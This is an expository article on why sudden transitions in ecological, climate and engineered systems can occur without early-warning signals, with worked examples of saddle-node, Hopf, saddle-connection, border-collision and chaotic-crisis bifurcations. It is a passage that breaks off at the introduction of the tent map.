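# Sudden transitions without early-warning signals: chaotic crises, non-saddle-node bifurcations and how to recognise them

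## What the standard warning signals measure and what they assume

Lakes, fisheries, ice sheets and power grids can change very little for years while the conditions around them slowly worsen, then shift quickly to a different state. Such shifts are damaging and often hard to reverse, so ecologists, climate scientists and engineers look for signs of them in records made beforehand. An early-warning signal is a change in the statistics of such a record that theory predicts before the transition. Most of the signals in use rely on critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the threshold. Its fluctuations therefore grow larger and last longer.

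Some sudden transitions do not fit this idea. A chaotic system keeps moving irregularly within a bounded set of states. That set can break up or suddenly expand when it touches an unstable set, an event called a crisis. The usual statistics need not change beforehand. The indicators can also stay flat or move in the wrong direction in certain population models that advance in yearly steps, and in shifts that spread across a landscape as a moving front. A full numerical example of the standard case helps explain why.

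### A marble in a tray

Imagine a marble in a shallow dent in a tray. A film of syrup makes the marble slide slowly instead of rocking back and forth. Somebody is gradually lifting one end of the tray.

The state of this system is the position of the marble. The tilt of the tray is a parameter, a quantity set by outside conditions that changes slowly or not at all. The bottom of the dent is an attractor, the set of states that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. Here the set is a single point. *Predicting Climate Tipping as a Noisy Bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2011) uses a real pendulum as its example of a point attractor, since friction always brings the pendulum to rest hanging straight down. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, a combination of several rhythms, or a chaotic set.

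The basin of attraction is the set of starting positions from which the marble ends up at the bottom of the dent. On the downhill side, the basin stops at the rim. The rim is an unstable state because a marble could balance there, but the slightest nudge would send it one way or the other.

As a tray with a marble resting in a dent tilts, the bottom of the dent and its downhill rim move towards each other. At a critical angle they merge and the marble slides away. Tilting the tray back by a degree does not return the marble to the dent. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behaviour when a parameter, here the angle, passes a critical value. In a saddle-node, or fold, bifurcation, a stable state (the bottom of the dent) and an unstable state (the rim) merge and vanish.

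Just short of the critical angle, the marble still rests in the dent, but the floor around it is almost flat, so it rolls back slowly after a slight push. The standard signals are meant to detect this slow return.

### The arithmetic of slowing down

The simplest equation with a saddle-node bifurcation is

dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state and m the parameter. For positive m there are two resting states, √m and −√m. If x lies a little above √m, then x² exceeds m and x falls back; if it lies a little below, x rises. So √m is the attractor. At −√m the signs are the other way round and any departure grows. The basin of √m is everything above −√m, and a system that starts below −√m runs off towards minus infinity, which stands here for a jump to some distant state. As m falls to zero the two resting states meet and disappear.

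The distance from the attractor, y = x − √m, obeys dy/dt = −2√m·y − y². When y is small, the squared term is negligible, so dy/dt ≈ −ky with k = 2√m. Here k is the local decay rate, the rate at which a small disturbance dies away. The recovery time is 1/k, which grows without bound as m falls to zero.

Real systems receive small random pushes all the time. Suppose that the pushes are independent of each other and add s² per unit of time to the variance of y. Recovery removes variance at the rate 2k times the variance already present. The two balance when

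variance = s²/(2k).

Between two readings a time Δt apart, the deviation present at the first shrinks by the factor exp(−kΔt), and everything else in the second reading is new noise. The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value in a record and the next, is therefore exp(−kΔt). *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives both the variance and the autocorrelation in terms of the distance to the threshold. In the notation used here, the variance is s²/(4√m) and the autocorrelation is exp(−2√m·Δt).

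With noise of size s = 0.02 and a reading every Δt = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| | m = 1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable state √m | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Local decay rate k | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recovery time 1/k | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Most of the increase in variance comes late, as it has only doubled by the time m has fallen three quarters of the way to zero.

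Because s appears in the formula for the variance but not in the one for the autocorrelation, stronger noise alone increases the variance without changing the autocorrelation. This is a good reason to compute both.

Many records come in steps by nature, such as an annual count of a population. The matching model is

y(n+1) = c·y(n) + noise

where c is the fraction of a deviation that is left after one step. If the noise has variance θ², the variance of y must satisfy V = c²V + θ², so V = θ²/(1 − c²). This too grows without limit as c approaches 1. For c = 0.37 the factor 1/(1 − c²) is about 1.16, and for c = 0.9048 (rounded to 0.90 in the table) it is about 5.5, a rise of 4.8 times.

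The continuous calculation gave a larger, tenfold rise because θ² also grows when readings come from a continuous system. The noise that accumulates between two readings decays more slowly near the threshold, which here increases θ² by a factor of 2.1. Multiplying this by the first factor gives ten. In a system that runs in steps with noise of constant size, only the first factor applies.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea of slowing down to Van Hove's work on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and credit Wissel with extending it to systems near a local bifurcation. *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* points to two bifurcations where slowing down also occurs, with k falling to zero, but a sudden shift need not follow: the transcritical, in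 which two resting states exchange stability, and the Hopf, in which a resting state gives way to an oscillation. A rising indicator is therefore evidence that stability is weakening, but not by itself evidence that a collapse is coming.

### From a record to an indicator

No instrument measures k directly. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) describes the three-step procedure that Held and Kleinen proposed in 2004 for estimating k from a single record. Most later work follows the same steps.

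The analyst first interpolates the record to make the readings evenly spaced, because c is a fraction per step and means little if the steps differ in length. The spacing should be short compared with the recovery time of the weakening motion, but long compared with the recovery times of everything else in the system. In the example above, a spacing of 0.5 is rather coarse at m = 1, where it equals the recovery time. However, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) warn in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* that filling gaps can create correlations that the system never had.

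The next step is to detrend the data, because the attractor moves as conditions change, and the resulting trend makes neighbouring values similar for reasons unrelated to recovery. Analysts usually subtract a moving average that gives nearby readings more weight than distant ones. If the averaging window is too wide, part of the trend remains, but if it is too narrow, the average follows the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for, and subtracting it removes them.

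The remaining values fluctuate around zero. The analyst takes a window of consecutive readings, finds the factor c that best predicts each value from the one before, moves the window forward by one reading and repeats. Each c converts to a decay rate through k = −ln(c)/Δt. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 readings per window and give half the record as a common starting point. A long window gives steadier estimates but averages over a period when k may have changed.

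Most studies judge whether the indicator is rising by computing Kendall's τ, its rank correlation with time, which is 1 if the indicator always rises and −1 if it always falls.

Dakos and colleagues tested the whole procedure on simulated data from a model with a known saddle-node bifurcation. In the model, a resource such as vegetation grows and loses biomass to grazing. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. With a moving average one tenth as wide as the record and windows of 485 readings, the autocorrelation rose almost in a straight line (τ = 0.944). In 1,000 artificial records with the same correlations but no approaching threshold, so strong a trend almost never appeared by chance (P ≤ 0.001). The standard deviation also rose, but its trend missed the customary 5% significance level (P = 0.073). Field data are unlikely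 to give clearer results, because this record came from a known saddle-node and had 970 evenly spaced readings with no gaps.

The best-known evidence from real events comes from ancient climates. Thompson and Sieber review a 2008 analysis of eight abrupt shifts, including the end of the warm "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago. Autocorrelation rose before all eight, but the researchers chose those records because a shift had occurred. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that such a selection can itself exaggerate the trends, and that the method's false-alarm rate can be measured only on systems that did not shift.

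Predicting a date is harder still. Extending a straight line through the rising values of c until it reaches 1 can give a date that is too late. Thompson and Sieber tried this on a simulation known to pass through a saddle-node and on an ice-core record from before the end of the last glaciation, and in both the shift came earlier than the line predicted. The table above shows one reason. A line through the autocorrelations at m = 1 and m = 0.25 reaches 1 only after m has fallen by almost 2, whereas the bifurcation occurs when it has fallen by 1. If m falls at a steady pace, the predicted time is nearly twice the actual time. Noise shortens the actual time further, because a chance push can carry the system out of its shrinking basin before m reaches zero.

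### What has to be true for the method to work

The procedure assumes that the system stays close to a slowly drifting equilibrium, that the random pushes on it are small and have constant statistical properties, that only one direction of motion is losing stability, and that the measured variable moves in that direction. Thompson and Sieber summarise much of this as a ranking of rates, in which the parameter must drift much more slowly than the weakening motion recovers, and that motion must recover much more slowly than all the others.

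The first assumption is that the system has an equilibrium, because k is defined by it and the formulas above describe small departures from it. A system on a chaotic attractor is never at rest, and its variance mostly reflects the attractor's shape and size, with no simple link to any k.

The assumption of slow forcing eventually fails even in the ideal case. If m falls at a rate r, the state lags behind its moving equilibrium by roughly r/(4m), so the lag is a hundred times larger at m = 0.01 than at m = 1. Thompson and Sieber point out that very close to the bifurcation the drift always becomes faster than the recovery. From then on, the system fails to keep up with its equilibrium, and the formulas for a settled state no longer apply to the record.

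How small the noise must be also depends on the distance to the threshold. At m = 0.01, the edge of the basin lies 0.2 below the attractor, which is about six standard deviations. At m = 0.001, the edge is 0.063 away and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.056, so the system will soon leave the basin.

The pushes should also keep the same strength and be independent from one moment to the next. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examined the case where they are not independent and each push resembles the last. In their model, the variance and the autocorrelation still rise as the system approaches the threshold, and the variance even rises faster, but the stronger autocorrelation means an analyst needs longer windows to estimate either one reliably.

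The last two assumptions concern systems with many variables. Near a saddle-node, such a system's recovery from disturbances usually slows along only one direction in the space of states. An instrument that records a mixture of directions picks up only part of this slowing. Suppose that the readings in the worked example also contain an unrelated fluctuation with a constant variance of 0.001. The recorded variance then rises from 0.0011 at m = 1 to 0.002 at m = 0.01. It less than doubles instead of rising tenfold, although the bifurcation is the same. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a variable can give warning only if it has a strong component along the critical mode, the pattern of change whose recovery is slowing down.

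### Three meanings of "no warning"

There are three possible reasons why nobody saw a warning signal before a system shifted. The signal may have been too weak or too late to use, it may have appeared in a statistic or variable other than the one recorded, or there may have been no signal. More data can help with a weak signal, and a different measurement can help with a hidden one, but neither helps if there was no signal.

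Honeybee colonies illustrate how weak the signal can be. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard colony models do slow down as the death rate of foraging bees rises and the colony shrinks to nothing through a transcritical bifurcation. But when one of these models was simulated with noise, one-year records showed no significant and lasting trend in variance or autocorrelation at any sampling rate. In idealised records of 10,000 days, significant trends took about 1,600 days, or more than four years, to emerge. That is of little use to a beekeeper, who may lose an infested colony in one or two years.

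The same team also examined ten real hives in northern Italy, five of which collapsed under an infestation of parasitic mites. They scored each indicator by how well its trend separated the collapsing hives from the survivors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily temperatures and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, and the fall in average temperature did a little better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely. Hive temperature also followed colony strength only loosely, so the indicators may have done poorly partly because temperature obscured the signal, as well as because the signal was weak. Whether a warning comes too late can also depend on the method. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* compared several techniques on ecological records and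 found that some gave clear signals, while others gave none or gave them too late for managers to act.

The main example in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* is a model of a population divided into age classes, which collapses at an ordinary saddle-node. Recovery from disturbances slows before the collapse, as it must near a saddle-node, but variance and autocorrelation rise only in the juveniles. Surveys of exploited fish stocks often count only the older animals, so they would miss this rise. Under some kinds of disturbance, the rise is absent from every age class because the disturbances do not push the population in the direction in which recovery is slowing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a lack of clear signals is not evidence that a system is far from its threshold.

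Where no precursor exists, the decay rate k stays well above zero until the state is gone. The variance, s²/(2k), and the autocorrelation, exp(−kΔt), are then not expected to change, and a longer record or a better instrument would only show more precisely that they are constant. Dakos and colleagues mention that such missed alarms can come from shifts triggered by a major disturbance or from chaotic dynamics far from any local bifurcation. The literature is large but offers limited guidance on these cases. According to Hastings and colleagues, existing approaches deal almost exclusively with a parameter that moves slowly towards a bifurcation under small Gaussian noise, the conditions under which k can be expected to fall.

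## Which bifurcations weaken a state before it is lost, and which do not

The worked example in the previous section ended at a saddle-node, the bifurcation that most of the literature on early-warning signals is about. Most other kinds of bifurcation also slow a system's recovery beforehand, and several of those end in a jump. Recovery can slow before gentle, fully reversible changes too.

### Safe, explosive and dangerous bifurcations

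Thompson, Stewart and Ueda (1994), in *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems*, listed the bifurcations that a system that steadily loses energy, for example through friction, can typically undergo as one parameter changes slowly. They sorted them by whether the attractor changes continuously or abruptly, because this determines what an observer would see.

At a safe bifurcation, a new attractor grows continuously out of the old one, so the system does not jump, and it retraces its path if the parameter is reversed. At an explosive bifurcation, the attractor suddenly becomes much larger. The system still lingers in its old region, with bursts through the new one, and reversing the parameter restores the old behaviour. At a dangerous bifurcation, as with the marble in the tilted tray, the attractor disappears and the system jumps to another one, possibly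 of a different type. Reversing the parameter slightly does not restore the old state.

These names are technical terms, and Thompson and Sieber point out that a structural column can break at a "safe" buckling bifurcation. They also give a precursor for each of the 18 types on the list. The table below groups the types by whether the local decay rate k falls to zero.

| Class | k falls to zero | k need not fall; what changes instead |
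|---|---|---|
| Safe (4 types) | Supercritical Hopf; supercritical Neimark–Sacker; supercritical period-doubling | Band merging: the gap between the bands shrinks |
| Explosive (6 types) | Flow explosion; map explosion; two intermittency explosions | Two interior crises: the system lingers near the approaching unstable set |
| Dangerous (8 types) | Saddle-node of a point; saddle-node of a cycle; subcritical Hopf; subcritical Neimark–Sacker; subcritical period-doubling | Saddle connection: the period of the cycle grows without limit. Two boundary crises: the system lingers near the approaching unstable set |

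At a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a cycle gains a second frequency, and at a period-doubling, it begins to repeat only every two laps. A flow explosion is a saddle-node bifurcation on a closed loop, so when the resting state vanishes, the system starts to travel round the loop. The map explosion is the same event for a cycle, and the intermittency explosions turn a point or a cycle into chaos. In band merging, separate pieces of a chaotic attractor join. The four crises occur when a chaotic attractor touches an unstable set, which may be a simple cycle or itself chaotic.

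The decay rate falls to zero in 12 of the 18 types, including five of the eight dangerous ones. These counts don't measure how often each type occurs. Thompson and Sieber regard the saddle-node of a resting state as the most common bifurcation in scientific applications. If they are right, slowing is more common than the table suggests.

The six exceptions are all global bifurcations. The decay rate k describes how fast small disturbances near the attractor die out, and it need not depend on the distance to a separate unstable set. In a local bifurcation, by contrast, the attractor itself loses the stability that k measures.

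The list omits the transcritical bifurcation, which is common in population models. It occurs where two equilibria cross, and one of them must exist at every parameter value, such as a population of zero with no immigration. A little immigration removes the crossing. Similarly, Thompson and Sieber leave out the pitchfork, the textbook model of a buckling column, because no real column is perfectly straight.

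### The same slowing before a jump and before a gentle change

The Hopf bifurcation shows most clearly why slowing and jumping are separate matters. Take a system that spirals in towards a resting state, and let r be its distance from that state. The two forms of the bifurcation are

dr/dt = −mr − r³ (supercritical)

dr/dt = −mr + r³ (subcritical)

with m falling slowly to zero. For small r the cubic term is negligible, so in both forms a small disturbance dies away at the rate m. The decay rate follows exactly the same course in each.

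The cubic term determines what happens next. In the supercritical form it pulls the system inwards, and once m is negative the system settles on a small cycle whose radius, r = √(−m), grows from zero. In the subcritical form it pushes the system outwards. While m is still positive, an unstable cycle at r = √m marks the edge of the basin. The edge is 0.2 from the resting state at m = 0.04 and 0.1 at m = 0.01. At m = 0 the basin has shrunk to nothing and the system moves to a distant attractor.

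A chemical reactor model in *Computational Bifurcation Analysis* (Dankowicz and Sieber, 2024) contains both forms. For one setting of the other parameters, the resting state is unstable while a parameter σ lies between about 0.567 and 0.634. If σ comes down from above 0.634, an oscillation grows smoothly from zero. If σ rises from below 0.567, the reactor jumps straight to an oscillation in which the reagent variable swings through roughly half its possible range, and the oscillation stops only when σ falls back to about 0.565. The decay rate k reaches zero at both ends of the interval, so an engineer watching only k could not tell which end the reactor was approaching.

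*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) uses "subcritical" for the Hopf bifurcation in which a stable cycle grows gradually from zero. In standard usage, followed by Dankowicz and Sieber and by Thompson and Sieber, that form is called supercritical, and "subcritical" means the form in which the system jumps. A reader who applied the 2013 definition to the other papers would conclude that the dangerous Hopf bifurcation is harmless.

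Period-doubling also has a gradual form and a jumping form, and recovery slows before both, with deviations that change sign at every step.

Unlike at a saddle-node, the system oscillates as it returns to rest. If it turns at an angular speed w and the random pushes have no preferred direction, the autocorrelation between readings a time Δt apart is exp(−mΔt)·cos(wΔt). With closely spaced readings, the autocorrelation rises towards 1, as it does before a saddle-node. With readings a quarter of a turn apart, the cosine is zero, so the autocorrelation stays at zero until the bifurcation. The variance still rises, since it depends on m alone. A flat autocorrelation in an oscillating system may therefore be due to the sampling interval.

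### Slowing with no collapse to follow

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested the indicators on changes that do not end in a jump. They began with a standard model of vegetation under grazing,

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

where V is the biomass, c the maximum grazing rate and K the biomass that the land could carry without grazing. Changing K changes the kind of decline. With K = 10, the vegetation collapses at a saddle-node when c reaches about 2.6. With K = 5.2 it falls steeply but continuously, and with K = 2 it declines smoothly and there is no bifurcation at all. At each grazing rate they simulated the model with the same sequence of random pushes and computed the standard deviation and the autocorrelation from 200 readings.

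Both indicators rose in all three cases, though less steeply for K = 2. In the equation for K = 2, the decay rate k is 1 with no grazing, falls to a minimum of 0.5 at c = 1, where half the biomass is left, and rises back to 0.7 by c = 1.9. Variance is s²/(2k), so it doubles between c = 0 and c = 1. Over the same range, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61 with one reading per unit of time.

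The saddle-node example in the previous section gave the same changes between m = 1 and m = 0.25, by which point the system was three quarters of the way to a collapse. The grazing model with K = 2 has no collapse, and more grazing makes the indicators fall again. An analyst who saw only the first part of either record could not tell from these two numbers which system it came from.

Kéfi and colleagues found the same pattern before two gradual bifurcations. If grazing losses are proportional to the biomass V, so that the loss is cV, the resting state is K(1 − c) and the decay rate is 1 − c. Both reach zero at c = 1, where there is a transcritical bifurcation. In a consumer-resource model, the indicators rose as an increasing resource supply brought the system to a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. Boettiger and colleagues cite a laboratory example of a transcritical bifurcation, in which researchers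 cut the food of water fleas until the population could no longer replace itself. The indicators rose before the population died out.

Kéfi and colleagues conclude that slowing indicates that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not what kind of change is coming. They suggest also looking at the state itself. Before a transcritical bifurcation, at least one variable moves visibly toward zero, and before a Hopf bifurcation, disturbances cause decaying oscillations. Before a saddle-node bifurcation, the state often changes too little to notice. Checking the state helps when the mean can be measured and the model is roughly known, but it does not distinguish the two forms of the Hopf bifurcation, since the same decaying oscillations precede both.

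### Three overlapping sets

Boettiger and colleagues drew these relations as three overlapping circles, one each for rapid shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down, and discussed five of the resulting regions.

| Region | Rapid shift | Bifurcation | Slowing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | Yes | Saddle-node |
| II | Yes | Yes | No | Crises of chaotic attractors; some shifts that spread through space |
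| III | No | Yes | Yes | Supercritical Hopf; transcritical |
| IV | No | No | Yes | The smooth decline studied by Kéfi and colleagues |
| V | Yes | No | No | A large outside shock; a chance switch between states; a long transient |

Most of the experiments fall in region I. Boettiger and colleagues list laboratory cultures of yeast and of cyanobacteria, and a whole lake to which researchers added a predator. In each case the researchers had good reason to expect a saddle-node before they began. The experiments show that slowing can be detected where theory predicts it, but they do not show how many natural systems belong in region I.

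The diagram is a useful corrective, but two of the judgements made with it need adjusting. The age-structured population model from the previous section belongs in region I, rather than region II where Boettiger and colleagues place it, because its recovery slows before the collapse. Counting only adults does not reveal this slowing.

They also write that an analyst must establish a saddle-node mechanism before using slowing as a warning. The table of precursors suggests a looser condition, that the analyst needs to establish only that the state will lose its own stability gradually. Slowing also precedes the jump at a subcritical Hopf bifurcation and at three other dangerous types, in addition to the saddle-node of a resting state.

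Region II is where the standard indicators fail outright. Crises are its best-known members, but two simpler cases show the mechanism without any chaos.

### A cycle that runs into a saddle

A saddle point is a resting state that attracts along some directions and repels along others, like the middle of a mountain pass. Suppose a system moves round a stable cycle and a slowly changing parameter brings part of the cycle closer to a saddle. At the critical value, the cycle passes through the saddle and becomes a homoclinic orbit, a loop that leaves the saddle and returns to it. Beyond that value, the loop breaks and the system ends up on another attractor. Thompson and Sieber call this a saddle connection and identify it with the "basin boundary collision" that Marten Scheffer's 2009 book on critical transitions describes for fish, zooplankton and phytoplankton.

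The period grows because the system moves slowly near any resting state, including an unstable one. If the saddle repels at rate 1 and attracts at rate 2, the system arrives on each lap at a small distance d from the path that leads straight into the saddle. That distance then grows as d·exp(t), so it reaches 1 after a time ln(1/d). This time is 2.3 for d = 0.1, 4.6 for d = 0.01 and 6.9 for d = 0.001, so each tenfold reduction in d adds about 2.3 to the period.

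Meanwhile the attracting direction shrinks the other coordinate from 1 to exp(−2t), which equals d² by the time the system leaves. If the rest of the lap changes this only by a shift p, which the parameter controls, the next lap begins at

d(next) = d² + p.

The cycle is the value of d that repeats from lap to lap, and it reaches the saddle when p falls to zero. A small difference in d between two states is multiplied by 2d after one lap. At d = 0.1 a fifth of the disturbance is left after a lap, and at d = 0.01 only a fiftieth. Averaged over the time spent near the saddle, the decay rate is 0.70 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, and it tends to 1, the difference between the saddle's two rates. The cycle therefore recovers more fully from disturbances as it nears its end. The lap-to-lap autocorrelation would fall, and an analyst following the usual rule would read this as growing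 stability.

The period does change, and other models show the same growth. *Bifurcations of nonlinear dynamics in coupled twin spin masers* (2024) models two devices in which atomic spins sustain an oscillating signal, and finds that the period grows without limit as the cycle nears the unstable state with no signal. *Excitability mediated by localized structures* confirms the logarithmic law for another system, where the saddle's repelling rate determines how fast the period grows.

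A cycle's period can also lengthen without a jump following. This happens before a flow explosion run in reverse, when a saddle-node appears on the cycle and the system comes to rest there, on the same loop. In the reactor model of Dankowicz and Sieber, the period rises from 0.31 to 5 as σ falls from 0.520 to 0.50623, and then from 5 to 20 within a further 0.0001. With different settings, the same model has a saddle connection, and the period rises steeply there too, from 0.26 at σ = 0.440 to 5 at σ = 0.437.

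The two growth laws differ. Near a saddle-node, the slow passage obeys dx/dt = m − x² with m slightly negative, and takes a time π/√(−m). Moving ten times closer to the threshold multiplies this time by about 3.2, whereas near a saddle it only adds a constant. Telling the two laws apart requires many laps very close to the threshold, and noise may end the cycle before those laps occur. A single push of size 0.03 can end a cycle that passes the saddle at d = 0.03, when each lap still spends only 3.5 units of time near the saddle.

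### Kinks in the equations

The classification of 18 types leaves out systems whose rules change abruptly at a threshold, such as when a thermostat switches on, a sliding block sticks, or a diode begins to conduct. The equations for these systems have a kink or a break, and a state that reaches it can disappear while still fully stable.

A map with a single variable is enough to show this. At each step,

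x becomes m + 0.5x if x is below 0

x becomes m + 2x if x is above 0.

The two rules agree at x = 0, so the graph is continuous, but its slope changes there from 0.5 to 2. For negative m there are two resting states, at 2m and −m. With m = −0.1 they lie at −0.2 and 0.1. A system that starts at 0.05 goes to 0, −0.1, −0.15, −0.175 and on towards −0.2. One that starts at 0.15 goes to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and keeps growing. So −0.2 is the attractor and 0.1 is the edge of its basin.

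As m rises to zero, the two states approach each other, and at m = 0 they merge at the kink and vanish. For positive m, x grows by at least m at every step, on either side of the kink, so it never settles. This broadly resembles a saddle-node bifurcation, but the stable state's multiplier, the fraction of a deviation left after one step, is 0.5 for every negative m. With noise of variance θ², the variance of x is θ²/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33θ² and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5. Neither changes as m approaches zero, as long as the noise does not carry x across the kink.

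Noise does eventually carry the system across. With θ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.012. At m = −0.03, the kink is still five standard deviations from the attractor, and the indicators are flat. At m = −0.01, some fluctuations reach the steep side, which should raise the variance a little. By then, the edge of the basin is only 2.6 standard deviations away, and the system will soon escape by chance.

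Mathematicians call this a border-collision bifurcation, because a resting state collides with the border between two rules. Simpson and Meiss (2010), in *Aspects of Bifurcation Theory for Piecewise-Smooth, Continuous Systems*, credit the pioneering papers to Helena Nusse and her collaborators. Simpson and Meiss distinguish two general outcomes, which the Soviet mathematician Mark Feigin had already noted for maps. Either one resting state continues across the border, perhaps with different stability, or two resting states meet and annihilate, as in the example, which they call a nonsmooth fold. Near a nonsmooth fold, the distance between the two states shrinks in proportion to the remaining change in the parameter, while near a saddle-node it shrinks as the square root of that change.

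Simpson (2024), in *Nonsmooth folds as tipping points*, proved that in a system with several variables, no other attractor, such as a cycle of period two, can take over close by when both rules are linear. He found a quantity that increases by at least a fixed amount at every step, as x does in the example, so every path runs away. For rules that are only approximately linear near the border, he verified the result in one case and left the general statement as a conjecture. Paths that run away locally need not lead to a distant collapse, and one of his examples ends in a large, stable oscillation.

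Border collisions are well established in engineering. *Border Collision Bifurcations in Two Dimensional Piecewise Smooth Maps* reports that they are common in power-electronic switching circuits. Simpson (2024), in *A piecewise-linear fixed point theorem*, adds the onset of sticking in systems with friction and changes in the firing patterns of neurons and the length of trade cycles. In ecology and climate, the evidence comes more from models. The best known is Henry Stommel's model of ocean circulation as two connected boxes of water. The flow between the boxes depends on the absolute value of a density difference, which puts a kink in the equations.

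Budd and Kuske (2023), in *Dynamic tipping and cyclic folds, in a one-dimensional non-smooth dynamical system*, reduced a version of Stommel's model to

dx/dt = 2|x| − m.

For positive m the stable state is −m/2, and its decay rate stays at 2 until the state vanishes at m = 0. They conclude that nobody can judge the distance to such a threshold by watching for slowing. The system also tips sooner after passing the threshold than a smooth one does. If m falls at a rate of 0.01 and x = 10 counts as having tipped, their formulas give tipping at about m = −0.04 for the kinked equation and m = −0.11 for a comparable saddle-node.

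A threshold in an equation usually stands for a process that is fast or steep but still smooth, so Budd and Kuske also studied a version in which a curve of width a replaces the sharp corner. The merger is then an ordinary saddle-node, and the decay rate must fall to zero. The table compares how the decay rate changes for a = 0.01 and in the two pure cases.

| Distance to the threshold, m | Saddle-node, dx/dt = m − x² | Sharp kink | Rounded kink, a = 0.01 |
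|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.61 |

Nine tenths of the way to the bifurcation, the decay rate of the ordinary saddle-node has fallen by more than two thirds, and that of the rounded kink by less than 2%. About three quarters of the kink's slowing happens in the last hundredth of the range. Whether this slowing could serve as a warning depends on how fast the parameter changes. Budd and Kuske find that when the parameter's rate of change is much larger than a, the system behaves as if the corner were sharp, because it passes through the stretch where recovery slows before the slowing can affect its motion.

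## Crises: how a chaotic attractor is suddenly destroyed or enlarged

A chaotic attractor can collide with an unstable set, just as the cycle in the previous section collided with a saddle and disappeared. Depending on where they meet, the collision destroys the attractor, enlarges it or joins it to another one.

Chaos is irregular motion that follows from a rule with no randomness in it. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1987) review how many simple systems behave like this. The standard example is the logistic map, in which each value x between 0 and 1 determines the next:

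x becomes r·x(1 − x)

With r = 4, a path that starts at 0.3 continues to 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. A path that starts at 0.3001 stays close to it for a few steps, but after 12 steps the first path is at 0.55 and the second at 0.15. Small differences double at each step on average, so no measurement is precise enough for a long forecast. The values still stay within the interval, and in the long run they visit each part of it with a definite frequency.

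Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1982) studied the quadratic map, which is the logistic map in other units, and described how its chaotic region can suddenly widen or disappear. In a 1983 paper, they traced such changes to collisions between the attractor and an unstable cycle or resting state, and named these collisions crises. They found examples in maps of up to three dimensions and in systems of three differential equations. They also conjectured that crises cause almost all sudden appearances, destructions and changes in size of chaotic attractors.

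Grebogi, Ott and colleagues (1987) distinguished three types:

| Type | What the attractor touches | What becomes of it | What an observer sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crisis | An unstable set on the edge of its basin | It ceases to exist | The old chaos for a random time, then a departure to another attractor |
| Interior crisis | An unstable set inside its basin | It suddenly becomes larger | The old chaos, with irregular bursts outside the old range |
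| Merging crisis | An unstable set on the edge between its basin and that of a mirror-image attractor, which touches it too | The two become one | Long spells in each old region, with abrupt switches between them |

### An attractor that fills its basin

The logistic map has a boundary crisis at r = 4. The value 0 is a resting state, since the rule turns 0 into 0, but it is unstable because a small positive x grows almost fourfold at each step. It is also the edge of the basin. Values below 0 diverge to minus infinity, and so do values above 1, because the rule sends them below 0 at the next step.

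The rule's largest output is r/4, which it gives at x = 1/2. Applying the rule to r/4 gives the smallest value on the attractor, r²(4 − r)/16. At r = 3.9 the motion therefore stays between 0.095 and 0.975, and at r = 3.99 between 0.010 and 0.9975. At r = 4 the attractor fills the whole interval and touches 0. A path that hits 1/2 then goes to 1 and from there to 0.

Both standard indicators, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, can be calculated exactly at this threshold. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = sin²2θ, so the rule doubles the angle at each step, and in the long run all angles occur equally often. Since x = (1 − cos 2θ)/2 and cos 2θ has mean 0 and variance 1/2, x has mean 1/2 and variance 1/8. The next value is (1 − cos 4θ)/2, and because the product of cos 2θ and cos 4θ averages to zero, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.

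The linear formulas predict that the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation reaches 1 at a saddle-node. Here, at the last parameter value for which the attractor exists, the variance is moderate and successive values are uncorrelated. The usual conversion k = −ln(c)/Δt turns an autocorrelation c close to zero into a very high decay rate k, so an analyst who applied it would wrongly conclude that the system was exceptionally stable.

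### The indicators on the way to the threshold

The logistic map is a poor guide to the trend below r = 4, because the chaos there is interrupted by periodic windows, narrow ranges of r in which the attractor is a repeating cycle. At r = 3.83, the system repeats the values 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, and its lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.5, as for any cycle of three values. The indicators jump as r passes through these windows, for reasons unconnected with the crisis at r = 4.

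The tent map avoids this problem. It replaces the parabola with two straight lines of slope s:

x becomes s·x if x is at most 1/2

x becomes s(1 − x) if x is above 1/2.

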